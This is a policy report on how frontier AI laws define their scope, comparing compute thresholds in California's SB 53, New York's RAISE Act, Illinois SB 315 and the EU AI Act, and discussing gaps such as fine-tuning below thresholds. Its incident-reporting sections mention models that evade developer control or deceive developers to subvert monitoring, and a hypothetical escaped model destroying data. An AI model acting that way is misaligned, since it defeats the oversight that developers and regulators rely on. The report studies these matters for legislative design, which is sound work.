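# Should AI laws cover an activity or a hazard? Scope, gaps and multiple barriers

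## What a law's scope clause does

Laws aimed at the most advanced artificial intelligence date from the mid-2020s. Most of them apply to whoever trains a model (adjusts the numbers inside a program, using large amounts of data, until it performs well) with more than a set amount of computation. But the lawmakers were worried about what the finished system might do, or help someone do. A law's scope clause decides which things, people, places and times the law applies to. If the clause describes the wrong thing, the law can fail to address the danger even if the rest of it is excellent. Drafters faced this problem long before AI, and lawyers already have terms for it.

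### What, who, where and when

Legal scholar Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) separates four dimensions of a law's scope: material (what it regulates), personal (whom it regulates), territorial (where it applies) and temporal (when it applies). The paper's revised text quotes the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, which combined three of these in one sentence. The proposal covered providers who put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they were based; users located in the EU; and providers and users elsewhere if the system's output was used in the EU. A law applies to a case only if the case falls within every dimension of its scope. A clause could therefore describe dangerous systems perfectly and still miss one because the person running it is neither a provider nor a user, or because the obligations start at the point of sale and the problem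 arose before then.

A law's scope clause contains its trigger, the fact that brings someone under the law. The duty is what the law then requires of that person. The trigger and the duty can concern different things. Opening a restaurant triggers food hygiene law, and the duties that follow are about bacteria. Similarly, an AI law may apply to developers who carry out training above a certain size, and require them to assess whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Such a law does address hazards, and its duties may concern nothing else. But those duties bind only the people who meet the trigger, so a developer who reaches the same dangerous capability without meeting it has no duties under the law.

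Activity-based coverage applies when someone does a named thing, such as training a model, discharging waste or selling a product. Hazard-based coverage applies when something has a dangerous property or capability, whatever activity produced it. Coverage can also depend on the type of company, for instance its revenue or research spending (entity-based coverage), or on the purpose a system serves, such as hiring or lending (use-based coverage). These labels vary between authors. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal definitions of general-purpose AI by five mechanisms: a written description, a quantitative threshold, the context of use, formal designation by a public authority, and the kind of content a system produces. It classes training-compute thresholds as "capability-based", which is confusing because training compute measures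 how much computation the developer used rather than what the model can do.

### Hazard, risk and barrier

In regulation, "hazard" and "risk" mean different things, although they are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. In *Risk versus hazard*, a presentation on European chemicals policy, Ragnar Lofstedt defines a hazard as the potential of a substance, activity or process to cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity.

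The hazard of drain cleaner is its capacity to burn skin and throats, which it has both on a shop shelf and in a family's kitchen cupboard. The risk is how likely a burn is and how bad it would be, which depends on whether a toddler lives in the house. A barrier is a safeguard that can stop the hazard from causing harm even if other safeguards have failed, such as a child-resistant cap or a high shelf. Inspectors could easily enforce a law that applies to shops selling drain cleaner, but it would not cover an unlabelled bottle that an uncle brought home from his factory. A law about corrosive liquids within a child's reach would cover that bottle, but inspectors could not check every cupboard.

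In EU chemicals policy, "hazard-based" has the narrower meaning of acting on a substance's intrinsic properties without estimating how much of it people will be exposed to. The European Commission's *Fitness Check of the most relevant chemicals legislation (excluding REACH)* (2019) contrasts two approaches. Under specific risk assessment, officials estimate exposure case by case and restrict a substance if the result justifies it. Under what the Commission calls generic risk considerations, the legislature thinks about exposure once, in advance, and writes an automatic consequence into the law. The standard example is cosmetics, in which EU law bans, with strict exceptions, any substance officially classified as causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. Nobody has to work out how much of the substance a given lipstick delivers, because people put cosmetics directly on their bodies.

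The case for the automatic version rests largely on how little is known about exposure. ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), from a campaign group that favours this version, cites bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics. The EU's food safety authority set a tolerable daily intake in 2006, cut it tenfold in 2015, and cut it by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023, while people continued to eat and drink from the plastic. Opponents object that a substance's risk depends largely on the amount of exposure, which such a rule ignores.

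That dispute is about what should follow from a hazard, and on how much evidence. Hazard-based coverage, in the wider sense that matters for AI law, determines only who the law covers. The duty that follows might be a ban, or it might be a specific risk assessment in which the company carefully estimates exposure.

### Rules that miss

Any general condition for when a law applies will give the wrong result in some cases. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even where it serves its purpose badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive terribly. A rule is over-inclusive where it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive where it omits cases that its purpose calls for covering. Schauer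 imagines replacing a 55-mile-an-hour limit with an instruction to a police officer to "ensure safe driving". That leaves no obvious gaps, but drivers can no longer know in advance what will get them a ticket.

As a made-up example, suppose that 100 AI systems exist, 10 of them hazardous, and that a rule covers 12 systems, of which 7 are hazardous. The rule makes two kinds of error: it misses 3 hazardous systems and covers 5 harmless ones. It correctly leaves out the other 85, which are harmless. Counting errors can mislead, though, because one missed system, if it causes damage, may do far more harm than five needless compliance files.

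The errors also differ in how easily officials can repair them. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed". An official who admits a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, which seems a modest step. Extending the rule to bears and pigs takes more authority, and someone could object that the owner would have mentioned pigs if he had meant to exclude them. Schauer adds that this ranking depends on which official mistakes one thinks are worse. Still, it suggests that when the wording of an AI law leaves out a dangerous system, regulators and courts will often have to wait for the legislature to change it.

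### Six requirements for a legal definition

Drafters need some way to compare one scope clause with another. Schuett proposes six requirements and traces each to a legal source.

| Requirement | What the definition has to do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leave out cases that the law's objective gives no reason to regulate | Principle of proportionality |
| Not under-inclusive | Take in the cases that belong | Effectiveness |
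| Precise | Make clear whether a particular case falls inside | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) |
| Understandable | Keep to the natural use of words, so that in principle non-experts can apply it | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) |
| Practicable | Let people decide a case with little effort, from information they typically have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexible | Accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice |

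Under the proportionality principle in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action may not go beyond what is necessary to achieve its objectives. The vagueness doctrine comes from the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. In 1926 the Supreme Court condemned statutes so vague that "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess" at their meaning. Schuett draws only on EU and US law and does not claim that the list is complete.

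A company covered by an over-broad EU law can challenge it in court as disproportionate. There is no equally strong challenge to a law that covers too little, since effectiveness is a general aim whose meaning legal scholars dispute. Together with the problem of bears and pigs, this gives drafters reason to err on the narrow side, whatever the hazard.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the requirements of precision and coverage also conflict in the rules that define AI incidents. The EU AI Act counts any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, which is broad but very hard for a developer to test against its own data. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, instead sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anyone can apply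 these thresholds, but they exclude a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. The paper points to a middle course in DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, which sets measurable thresholds along several dimensions, including 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours and a financial impact above €100,000.

The term "artificial intelligence" does badly against the six requirements. Schuett finds the existing definitions vague and much too broad, since they include programs that play games. Some are also too narrow, because a definition based on achieving goals excludes a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, describes how such problems affected a task force that the New York City Council created in 2017 to address the city's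 automated decision systems. A city agency argued that the task force's definition might include spreadsheet formulas, and after eighteen months the group had narrowed its goal to working out which systems should face oversight at all. O'Shaughnessy still recommends a broad scope by default, narrower only where enforcement or a special harm requires it, because simple methods also hurt people. For example, the algorithm behind the 2020 uproar over British exam grades used decades-old statistical methods.

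### Naming the sources of risk

Schuett proposes that laws name whatever causes the risk instead of defining AI. He sorts the causes into technical approaches (how a system is made, for example by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward signals), applications (what people use it for, such as facial recognition) and capabilities (what it can do, such as manipulate physical objects). He judges that all three can be precise, understandable and practicable, but that each is under-inclusive on its own, and that approaches and capabilities are also over-inclusive. A law covering physical manipulation, for instance, would apply to vending machines as well as industrial robots. He therefore combines elements, as in a law that covers facial recognition systems for law enforcement if they rely on supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

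He claims that the combination reduces over-inclusion and increases precision, and the first claim at least is hard to dispute. But adding a condition with "and" can only shrink the set of covered systems, so it cannot fix under-inclusion and will often make it worse. Adding a condition with "or" has the opposite effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, suggests the "or" version, with one threshold for general capabilities and others for specific areas of risk, each sufficient by itself.

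| Rule (invented numbers) | Systems covered | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | Covered without need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 12 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| The first condition **and** a second | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The first condition **or** a second | 18 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The "or" rule misses one hazard instead of three, but it requires four more needless files. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the hazards are and how heavy the duty is. If a covered company only has to notify an authority, over-inclusion adds little burden.

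The proposal fits advanced AI less neatly than it fits facial recognition. A general-purpose model has no fixed application, and Schuett accepts that the scope of rules for very general systems may depend more on capabilities. He doubts that anyone could define generality precisely enough, and suggests naming capabilities that might lead to it, such as an agent's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance. Drafting such a trigger so that a court could apply it is a separate problem. Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, has a deeper worry about treating harms as risks at all. She argues that risk regulation works best on harms that can be counted, tends to assume that a technology will be used once its problems are fixed, and can make policy choices look like technical ones. On that view, the list of risks in a scope clause is a political choice, and the harms that are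 hardest to measure are the most likely to be left out.

### Why legislators settle for a proxy

Legislators can seldom define a law's scope directly by the thing that worries them. No document certifies that someone is a responsible driver, for example, so the law uses age instead. Age is a proxy, meaning a fact that is easy to check and tends to go along with what the rule is for.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to set the scope of regulation. US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain recordkeeping requirements, and the Dodd-Frank Act subjects banks with $250 billion or more in assets to heightened scrutiny by the Federal Reserve. A bank with $249 billion is hardly safer than one with $250 billion, and the report notes that most risks vary continuously while a threshold cuts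 at a single point. It describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

The usual proxy for AI is training compute, the number of computational operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the total number of operations, whereas "FLOPS" usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed. Laws set compute thresholds at values like 10^25 FLOP. A hypothetical cluster that sustained 10^19 operations per second would reach 10^25 FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

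Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for this proxy in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. It is quantifiable, developers can measure it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. Much of this amounts to precision and practicability. Early measurement is an advantage because duties can then apply before anyone is harmed.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is an imperfect sign of capability, which is itself an imperfect sign of risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out. That paper supports using compute as a first filter for scrutiny and some precautions, but not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler, who like the metric, also say that it should not determine by itself which safety measures are appropriate. A rough trigger is therefore tolerable so long as the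 resulting duty is mostly to look more closely.

Proxies can also go out of date, and the legal research institute LawAI expects any threshold to become obsolete. It says this could happen to compute thresholds through more efficient algorithms, distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one), and heavier computation when a model answers a question. It therefore wants definitions that officials can update quickly and regularly. California has gone part of the way. Its Department of Technology must report its recommendations under the act to the Legislature, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, but lawmakers must make any changes. Even an updated compute threshold would help only with dangers that training compute can track. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but finds that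 no existing threshold regime attaches an obligation to inference, the computation that a trained model performs when someone uses it.

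## What brings a developer under current frontier AI laws

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models, and all four laws use training compute to determine which developers they cover. Those developers' duties concern weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and similar dangers. Each law is therefore a hybrid, in which an activity triggers duties about a set of hazards.

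SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois postpones its heaviest requirements to 2028. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

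### The trigger in the three states

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The hypothetical cluster that reached 10^25 operations in about twelve days would need about 116 days to reach 10^26.

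The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model.

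SB 53 binds the "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model or has started to. The definition includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" the required computation, so a developer can be covered on the first day of a run, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. People who only use a finished model are not covered. For example, the act gives no duties to a company that rents access to someone else's frontier model and builds a hacking tool on it without training anything itself.

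New York and Illinois copied these definitions so closely that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in the three laws "materially identical". The laws still differ slightly in scope. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. SB 53 has no such exemption and no express territorial limit, so it may reach developers outside California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. New York and Illinois also define a "person" as an individual, a business or another nongovernmental organisation, which seems to leave out a government laboratory that trains its own model.

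All three states then divide frontier developers by revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, must report certain incidents, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year counts as a "large frontier developer". It must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks it finds in its internal use of its models. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

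The main penalties cover fewer developers than the duties do. In all three states, the fines for failing to report an incident apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would also have to report an incident, but none of the three acts sets a fine for it if it fails to do so.

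### The European trigger

The EU AI Act starts from capability and uses compute as evidence of it. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider below that threshold could still come under the rules, but the threshold probably decides most cases because it is the only part of the article that a company can apply to itself by calculation alone.

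According to the definition printed at artificialintelligenceact.eu, "high-impact capabilities" are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard is therefore relative to other models, and the definition mentions no particular danger.

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Paris and San Francisco, EU law presumes that the model carries systemic risk, while California does not class it as a frontier model. The Commission also uses a much lower threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Under its guidelines, summarised in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the criteria are at least 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or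 video from text. Meeting them is only an indication, and a model built for a single defined task, such as forecasting the weather, is likely to fall outside the category.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through delegated acts (secondary legislation that the AI Act authorises it to adopt), whereas changing California's figure requires the Legislature to amend the statute. The figure is still 10^25 in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments.

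### What the duties are about

The state acts organise their duties around "catastrophic risk", and their definitions of it match almost word for word. The definition combines a scale of harm with a list of ways in which the harm comes about. The scale is the one already mentioned, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must come from a single incident. In that incident a frontier model must do at least one of the following:

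- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Both parts of the definition must be met. A model that gives expert help with a nerve agent that could injure at most ten people does not pose a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense. Nor does a model whose bad medical advice injures thousands, because bad advice is not on the list. Short summaries can obscure this requirement. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, for example, lists the death toll and the weapons route as separate bullet points, which a reader could take for alternatives. It also gives the threshold as "50 or more" people, but the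 statute requires at least 51.

On the most natural reading, the requirement of "no meaningful human oversight" excludes attacks that people closely direct. If a criminal gang used a model to attack a chain of hospitals, but picked the targets itself and approved each step, the gang would be supplying the oversight. The attack could cause $2 billion in damage and still fall outside the cyberattack route, although it would fall inside if the gang had typed one instruction and left the model unsupervised.

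The acts also exclude some risks. A developer is not answerable for information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook. The other source must be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The acts also exclude the lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

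SB 53 gives no reason for setting the line at 50 people. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the number was 50 by the time the Assembly analyzed a later version. The terms around the number are also much less precise than the compute threshold. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", "cyberattack" or "expert-level assistance", though a company's lawyers might argue over any of them. The drafters could leave these terms vague because the 10^26 figure and the meaning of "foundation model" already determine who the law covers.

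The state laws address capability through the duties they impose on large frontier developers. A large frontier developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about them. The developer chooses those thresholds and can face a penalty if it doesn't follow its framework. This is a test of hazardous capability with some legal force, but it applies only to companies that already meet the compute and revenue conditions.

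The trigger is also part of the definition of the hazard. Catastrophic risk must come from a "frontier developer's" handling of a "frontier model", so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations cannot pose a catastrophic risk under these definitions, whatever it can do. California's SB 53 makes one exception, in its chapter protecting employees who report dangers, which defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. A safety employee at a frontier developer is therefore protected when warning the authorities about one of the company's smaller models. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also protects employees but keeps the narrower definition, and New York's amended act has no such chapter.

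The EU defines systemic risk far more broadly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't list the routes by which harm must occur. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* and the opening of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* set out what providers must do, which is to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate these risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

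### What a developer has to report

The duty to report a "critical safety incident" is the part of the state laws that comes closest to an actual accident. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
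- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. It excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke deception, since otherwise developers would have to report their own successful safety research. The developer's staff make the initial judgment about whether an episode showed "materially increased" risk.

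The threshold for theft and loss of control is low in that an injury to one person is enough, but it is high in other respects. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no incident to report under this definition, even though the thieves would hold the model permanently. If a model escaped its developer's control and wiped $300 million worth of another company's data, nobody would suffer bodily injury and the damage would fall short of $1 billion. The developer would have to report the event only if the model had also deceived it in the way the deception category describes.

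Weapons and autonomous crime are covered only if they meet the catastrophic-risk definition, which has much higher thresholds. Forty deaths from a model-assisted chemical attack would probably not qualify. The argument that the developer had foreseen a risk of more than 50 deaths, and that this risk partly came true, is a strained basis for a duty with a deadline. The definition also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would not qualify, even though they total $2 billion. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and political manipulation generally fall outside the definition, however many people they affect, because they do not match any of the listed routes to harm.

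California's drafters seem to have been uneasy about models below the compute threshold. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. Illinois repeats the sentence. Read literally, the sentence makes little sense, because the same chapter defines a critical safety incident as one involving a frontier model. But the intention is clear enough, and a developer could follow it by ignoring the model's size and applying the rest of the definition.

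The EU's term is "serious incident", which Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and so is serious property damage well below $1 billion. The theft of a model's weights with no further consequence is again hard to fit within this definition, although Article 55 separately requires providers to guard against it.

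| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Training a large foundation model, or starting to | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As California | Providing a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes from training compute |
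| **Number** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| **Who is bound** | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | As California, except for academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities | As California | Providers of such models |
| **Harm the duties address** | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, by listed routes | As California | As California | Large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
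| **Reportable incident** | Injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | As California | As California | Death or serious harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
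| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025 |

The deadlines start at different points. California's fifteen days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's deadline starts at that same point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer in those two states therefore cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation. In all three states, the 24-hour warning goes to whichever police or public safety authority is appropriate for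 the incident.

### How 10^26 became law

The American compute threshold began as a temporary measure. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to decide which AI models should be subject to federal reporting requirements. Until it did, the order applied them to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as viral genomes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators were already using the larger number. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to the order, and all three state acts use the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

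The state acts have no equivalent of the order's lower threshold for biological models, which was the only part of the trigger that depended on what a model had learned as well as on how much computation went into it. Because the acts cover only models "designed for generality of output", a specialised biology model would probably fall outside them whatever its size.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was the first serious attempt to put the threshold of 10^26 operations into state law. It covered models that took more than that to train and cost more than $100 million, with a separate test for expensive fine-tuning. Its duties were considerably heavier than those in force today. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The Legislature passed the bill, but Governor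 Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

In his veto message, Newsom objected to the scope clause because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, while ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In this report's terms, he thought the trigger was both under-inclusive and over-inclusive, and he wanted rules based on the actual risk.

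Newsom then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn the report's recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers into law, and calls the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations.

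The criticism of SB 1047's trigger applies to SB 53 almost unchanged. Like SB 1047, SB 53 ignores whether a system runs in a hospital or a video game, and it leaves out smaller models. But SB 53 mostly requires covered developers to publish reports, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped a release, so the objection that the trigger covers too much has lost much of its force. The objection that it covers too little still holds, and the Legislature more or less conceded it in a formal finding. The finding states that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

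The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They dropped the cost test and replaced most of the text with California's. Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies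 accountable for safety risks* (2026).

So the agreement among the three states is weaker evidence for 10^26 than it might seem, because nobody in this chain appears to have worked out independently that danger begins there. Legislators copied a figure that companies already knew, which is a good reason to choose it if the aim is for everyone to use the same one.

### The case for starting with compute

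California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year. SB 53 requires it to consider whether people can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to tell, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. As a trigger for coverage, training compute does well on all three criteria, while a direct test of hazard does badly on most.

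The biggest advantage of a compute threshold is probably advance notice. A developer has to reserve chips and electricity for a large training run, so before the run starts it knows roughly how many operations it will use. It cannot test whether a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen until the model exists. If the duties began only when such a test came back positive, a developer would not know during training whether it had to protect the weights or plan for incidents. A developer that preferred not to know could also put off testing.

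Training compute is also easier to measure than dangerous biological knowledge. A company can calculate its total from its training records, whereas testing for such knowledge takes specialists, and two competent teams can disagree about what counts as expert-level. The company and the regulator would then have to settle whether the law applied at all before they got to anything useful. Outsiders have more trouble verifying compute, because the transparency reports that the states require list a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the computation used to train it. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations files nothing, and an official who doubted the figure would have to estimate it from the company's hardware or open an investigation.

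The threshold also keeps the number of regulated firms small. One aim stated in SB 53's findings is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and Wharton describes the targets as the OpenAIs, Anthropics and Googles of the industry. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the number of developers of systemic-risk models at "a handful of companies". A regulator with a small staff can get to know that few companies well, and the companies can afford the paperwork. Because the three states use the same definitions, each company needs to work out only once whether it is a frontier developer.

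I think this case is strong for finding the first few developers that deserve a closer look. It depends on the most capable models also being the most likely to cause a catastrophe, which was a reasonable assumption when few companies could build anything close to them. But California's annual review is meant to keep the definition of "frontier model" at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the department does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". If the Legislature raises the threshold to keep pace with the leading companies, the law will stop covering models that now count as frontier models, even though they will be as capable as before.

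## Dangerous capability without a covered training run

A compute threshold works as intended only if a model cannot become dangerous without a large training run of its own. Developers can get around that condition in several ways, most of them ordinary engineering practice. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four: fine-tuning an existing model, training a model on another model's outputs, enlarging a smaller model, and using more computation each time the model answers a question. Pistillo and Villalobos made their estimates in early 2025, when they knew of no model above 10^26 operations, and relied largely on experiments with models far smaller than today's. They also point out that the researchers running those experiments were not trying to measure compute savings. The estimates show roughly how large each gap was then. Whether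 a gap is still open depends on the current statutes, some of which are newer than the estimates.

### Further training of an existing model

Suppose a developer has a model just below a threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, but further training of the old model might not if the law counts each run separately. Biden's executive order left unclear whether runs should be counted separately.

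But counting all fine-tuning would be burdensome. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the computation that went into the original model, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model more capable. They used a published scaling law in which loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.15. Measured loss varies by about 1%, so they required a fall of 2%, which takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

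SB 53 has no such minimum. It counts later fine-tuning of any size, so one developer gains nothing by splitting the work in two, but two developers might. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a start-up downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result look like a frontier model. But the act, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount on the model, and the start-up has used a fifth of that. On this reading, there would be a frontier model but no frontier developer, and the act's duties fall only on developers. The wording would also support a regulator who argued that the start-up's total should include the run it inherited, because the statute counts "the original training run".

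Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In the example, a third is 3 × 10^25 operations. The start-up stayed below that, so it is not a provider, although the laboratory still has duties for the original model. If the start-up had used 4 × 10^25 operations, it would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

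Under all these rules, fine-tuning counts only in proportion to the compute it uses. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one method that greatly improved a language model's performance with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations got the equivalent of a fivefold increase from 1% more compute, its legal total would be 5.05 × 10^25 operations, but its capabilities would match those of a model trained with 2.5 × 10^26.

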